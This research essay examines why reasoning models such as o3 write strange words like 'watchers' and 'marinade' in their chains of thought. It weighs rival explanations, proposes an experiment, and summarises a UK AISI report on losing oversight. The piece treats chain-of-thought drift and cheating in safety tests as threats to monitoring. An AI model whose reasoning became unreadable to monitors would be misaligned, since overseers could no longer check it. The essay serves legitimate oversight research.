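1a3orn argued that if strange wording is less efficient than English, companies have a financial reason to get rid of it and good reinforcement learning should push against it. Strange reasoning should then become rarer, and 1a3orn at first thought it had.

How strongly training pushes against a word depends on how much reward the word costs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how behaviours spread during reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the idea is that the share π of attempts containing a behaviour changes as

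d(log π)/dt = cĀ,

where Ā is the average advantage of the attempts that contain it and c is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With c fitted on a single run, a related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. The report studied behaviours and rewards, but the same reasoning should apply to words.

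In the invoice example, attempts with "ghost cent" succeeded 72 percent of the time and attempts with "rounding error" 70 percent. If each term appears in half of the attempts, the average reward is 0.71 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so

Ā = (0.72 − 0.71)/0.45 ≈ 0.02.

"Ghost cent" therefore spreads slowly. A word that is unrelated to success and carries no penalty has an Ā of zero, so its share changes only by chance. If a filler word appears in half of the attempts and adds 0.002 in length penalties, its share shrinks about a tenth as fast as the share of "ghost cent" grows. So 1a3orn's argument works for words that noticeably reduce the reward, but a nearly harmless word could survive for a long time.

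A useless word can also spread by association. Suppose a model happens to write "marinade" after a good idea in several successful attempts. Training then makes both the good idea and the habit of writing "marinade" after such ideas more likely. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins while wearing red socks and then wears them to every important game. Caleb Biddulph, who made a similar argument, calls the result "vestigial reasoning". With enough varied attempts, the increases and decreases in the word's probability should roughly cancel out, but training uses a limited sample, so they may not.

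Meta observed something like this while training CWM, an open model for programming. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it could increase again, especially on software tasks the model worked through as an agent, because training reinforced some successful attempts that contained it. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not reliably remove useless text, even when it penalises it on average.

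Before publishing *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose suggested a variant explanation in which the strange words' meanings are irrelevant but each word gives the network another step of computation. Jose expected that removing the words would hurt performance, but not by much. In a later test, cutting off the illegible part reduced accuracy by 53 percent, but the cut also removed readable text.

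### The argument over o3

1a3orn initially gave the o3 transcripts little weight, suspecting that researchers had picked perhaps one in a thousand for its weirdness. Another participant replied with published figures showing that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in web text, and that "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens in the safety tests. 1a3orn conceded that the words were very common, but still thought the published examples were not representative.

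Schoen's main reply relied on samples from before o3's safety training. These samples contained few of the long repetitions, yet words such as "watchers" were already changing in use. Arguments that the repetitions are useless therefore don't explain the changes in meaning. Schoen claims that outcome-based training causes semantic drift unless developers do something to prevent it, not that o3 invented a language or that its wording was the best available. In support, he also cites a 2024 OpenAI study in which training a model only for correct answers made its solutions to school mathematics problems harder to follow.

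nostalgebraist agreed that the repetitions probably did nothing, but found even the earlier o3 samples much harder to read than other models' reasoning, including R1-Zero's. Some of those other models are more capable than o3, so good reasoning evidently doesn't require such wording. nostalgebraist attributes the difference to the way OpenAI trains its models, which also develop verbal tics in their replies. One version of GPT-5.2 often announced how it would handle a tense conversation, with headings such as "I want to say this gently (but firmly)". If the cause were specific to private reasoning, such habits would be less likely to appear in text meant for users.

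Schoen replied that some models' reasoning may be readable because their developers put pressure on it. DeepSeek gave R1 readable examples, and Anthropic trained some Claude models on reasoning from earlier ones and accidentally exposed reasoning to its reward process. Outsiders don't know what Gemini's and Grok's developers did.

nostalgebraist thought this made the theory almost impossible to test, because an unreadable model would support it and a readable one would only suggest that its developers had intervened. OpenAI did fine-tune o3's reasoning during safety training, and the text became more repetitive, which surprised Schoen. He answered that fine-tuning on examples and rewarding the reasoning directly are different kinds of pressure. He also accused the other side of inventing a new training mistake to explain every strange model.

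Both objections have some merit, because neither side knows enough about how companies trained their models. o3 is good evidence that words can change meaning without anyone intending it, but much weaker evidence that this happens by default, since there are few independent cases. 1a3orn argues that GPT-5 and its successors shouldn't count as separate evidence, because OpenAI probably trained them partly on o3's reasoning.

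### What the later models add

Other participants disputed the claim that newer models had stopped writing strangely. They pointed out that METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still included "marinade" and "illusions", and that Codex 5.3 mixed scripts more than earlier models. 1a3orn accepted this as good evidence. The newer models could have inherited the words from o3, but then it is unclear why OpenAI didn't filter them out. One participant suggested that nearly every o3 transcript contained some strange wording, which would have made a clean training set hard to assemble.

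Mythos 5 is a useful test because it comes from a company other than OpenAI. nostalgebraist had written that it would be surprising if Claude ever became as illegible as o3, and Schoen had noticed that Claude models lacked even mild compression, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining". Mythos 5 then produced nearly incomprehensible reasoning in a few training environments, which counts against the idea that only OpenAI's methods produce such text. But most of Mythos 5's reasoning was readable, and its reasoning about the card puzzle is closer to private notes than to "disclaim disclaim illusions".

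The explanations make different predictions, though some of their holders have not spelled these out. The table gives what each would most naturally imply.

| Explanation | Long repetitions | Harder or longer tasks | Length penalty | Removing the words | Future models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient shorthand | Rare, since they waste tokens | More labels, as concepts recur | More and shorter labels | Lower accuracy or longer reasoning | More shorthand |
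| Drift | No clear prediction | Amount of training matters more | Drift occurs with or without one | Deletion may hurt, but a plain equivalent works | More drift with more training |
| Leftovers | Common | More chances to appear | Fewer leftovers | Little change | Fewer, if training gets better at crediting useful steps |
| Borrowed human style | Rare | Terser notes | More note-taking style | Full sentences work about as well | Denser, but still decodable |
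| Training choices | Tied to a stage or company | Depends on the training tasks | Depends on the recipe | No single prediction | Different at each company |

The repetition results best fit the explanations based on leftovers and training choices. o3's repetitive strings waste tokens, and they seem to have become more common after safety training. GPT-5 also wrote blocks of dots. One reader of METR's excerpts noticed that nearly every block had exactly 16 dots, so the length of a block probably didn't record a running count, although METR had cut some of the dots.

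Task difficulty is less helpful for deciding between these explanations. DeepSeek V3.2 and Mythos 5 both became terser as they worked, which is consistent with both efficient shorthand and borrowed style. Jose found less legible reasoning on harder questions, but the faulty server may have contributed. The evidence on length penalties is also mixed, since V3.2 saved tokens in some ways and wasted them in others. Developers could test the effect of length penalties more directly by training two copies of a model, with and without a penalty, and comparing their vocabulary.

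Schoen says that Jose's paper mentions cases where paraphrasing illegible passages restored performance. This fits drift or borrowed style better than the idea that the exact words are essential. It also suggests that the passages had some recoverable content, which would be surprising if they were only leftovers.

No single explanation covers all the cases. Drift is the most natural explanation for "watchers", while the "marinade" strings look more like leftovers that safety training made worse. V3.2's abbreviations probably come from people, and the length penalty may have increased their use.

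### Changing one word throughout training

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by editing a single term in many episodes and repeating the test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Only OpenAI could run this experiment on "watchers" in o3, but others could run it on an open model that developed similar vocabulary.

At each checkpoint, researchers would collect attempts that contain the term and prepare four versions of the text up to and including the term: one unchanged, one with the term removed, one with a plain equivalent in its place, and one with neutral filler of the same length in its place. The model would continue from each version, and the researchers would compare accuracy, reasoning length and behaviours such as cheating. They would also need to make similar edits to an ordinary word, because any unfamiliar change might disturb the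 model.

The explanations predict different results:

- If the term is efficient shorthand, omitting it should lower accuracy or lengthen the reasoning, and the loss should grow as the model comes to rely on the term.
- If its meaning is drifting, a plain equivalent that works at an early checkpoint should stop working at a later one.
- If it is a leftover, omitting it should make little difference even after it has become common. If omission hurts but neutral filler works just as well as the term, the model was probably using the extra computation.
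- If it is borrowed human style, the original pretrained model should be able to continue from the strange text about as well as from full sentences.
- If a training choice is responsible, the term should spread suddenly at one stage, or only in copies trained with a particular recipe.

Researchers should also block the term so that the model can never write it. Editing finished text shows how the term affects what comes next, while blocking shows whether the model can do without the term. If the model quickly coins a replacement, it probably has some use for the concept.

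Researchers would need about 8,000 continuations of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, such as the difference between 72 and 70 percent accuracy, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing four versions at five checkpoints would take about 160,000. Detecting a large change in behaviour would take far fewer.

This test would also help to interpret training statistics. In December 2026, Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common (*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*). Such measurements could show that successful attempts contain "watchers" more often, but the word might accompany good reasoning without contributing to it. Removing the word would help to show whether it contributes.

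Researchers have edited o3's statements about being tested and paraphrased Claude's mathematics transcripts, but both tests changed larger pieces of text, so neither isolates the effect of a particular term.

### What specialists expect

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, assesses how people's ability to oversee AI systems might change. It draws on interviews with 25 specialists from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, as well as published research and the institute's own analysis. It concludes that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken unless developers intervene. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen, and finds that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

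The researchers consider the chain of thought the most informative signal for monitoring today, but think it is under significant pressure. In a summary for other researchers, Taylor defines "likely" in the report's ratings as a 55 to 75 percent chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The ratings are judgements, and not every interviewee necessarily endorses the recommendations. Taylor took a milder personal view of present oversight, calling it "not great, not terrible."

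The specialists disagreed about how far models use concepts that people don't have, and how much this matters. A model with such a concept might well coin a word for it, and even a careful translation might lose some of the word's meaning. If 1a3orn is right that most strange text imitates human notes, translation should be much easier. The specialists also disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. If it does, the dispute over vocabulary will matter less, because there will be fewer words to interpret.

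Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers preserve text-based reasoning where possible, avoid training on the signals they most need for monitoring, and track changes in models' internal representations. Taylor separately encourages researchers to measure whether concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether such changes make a model's internal state harder to read afterwards. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed.
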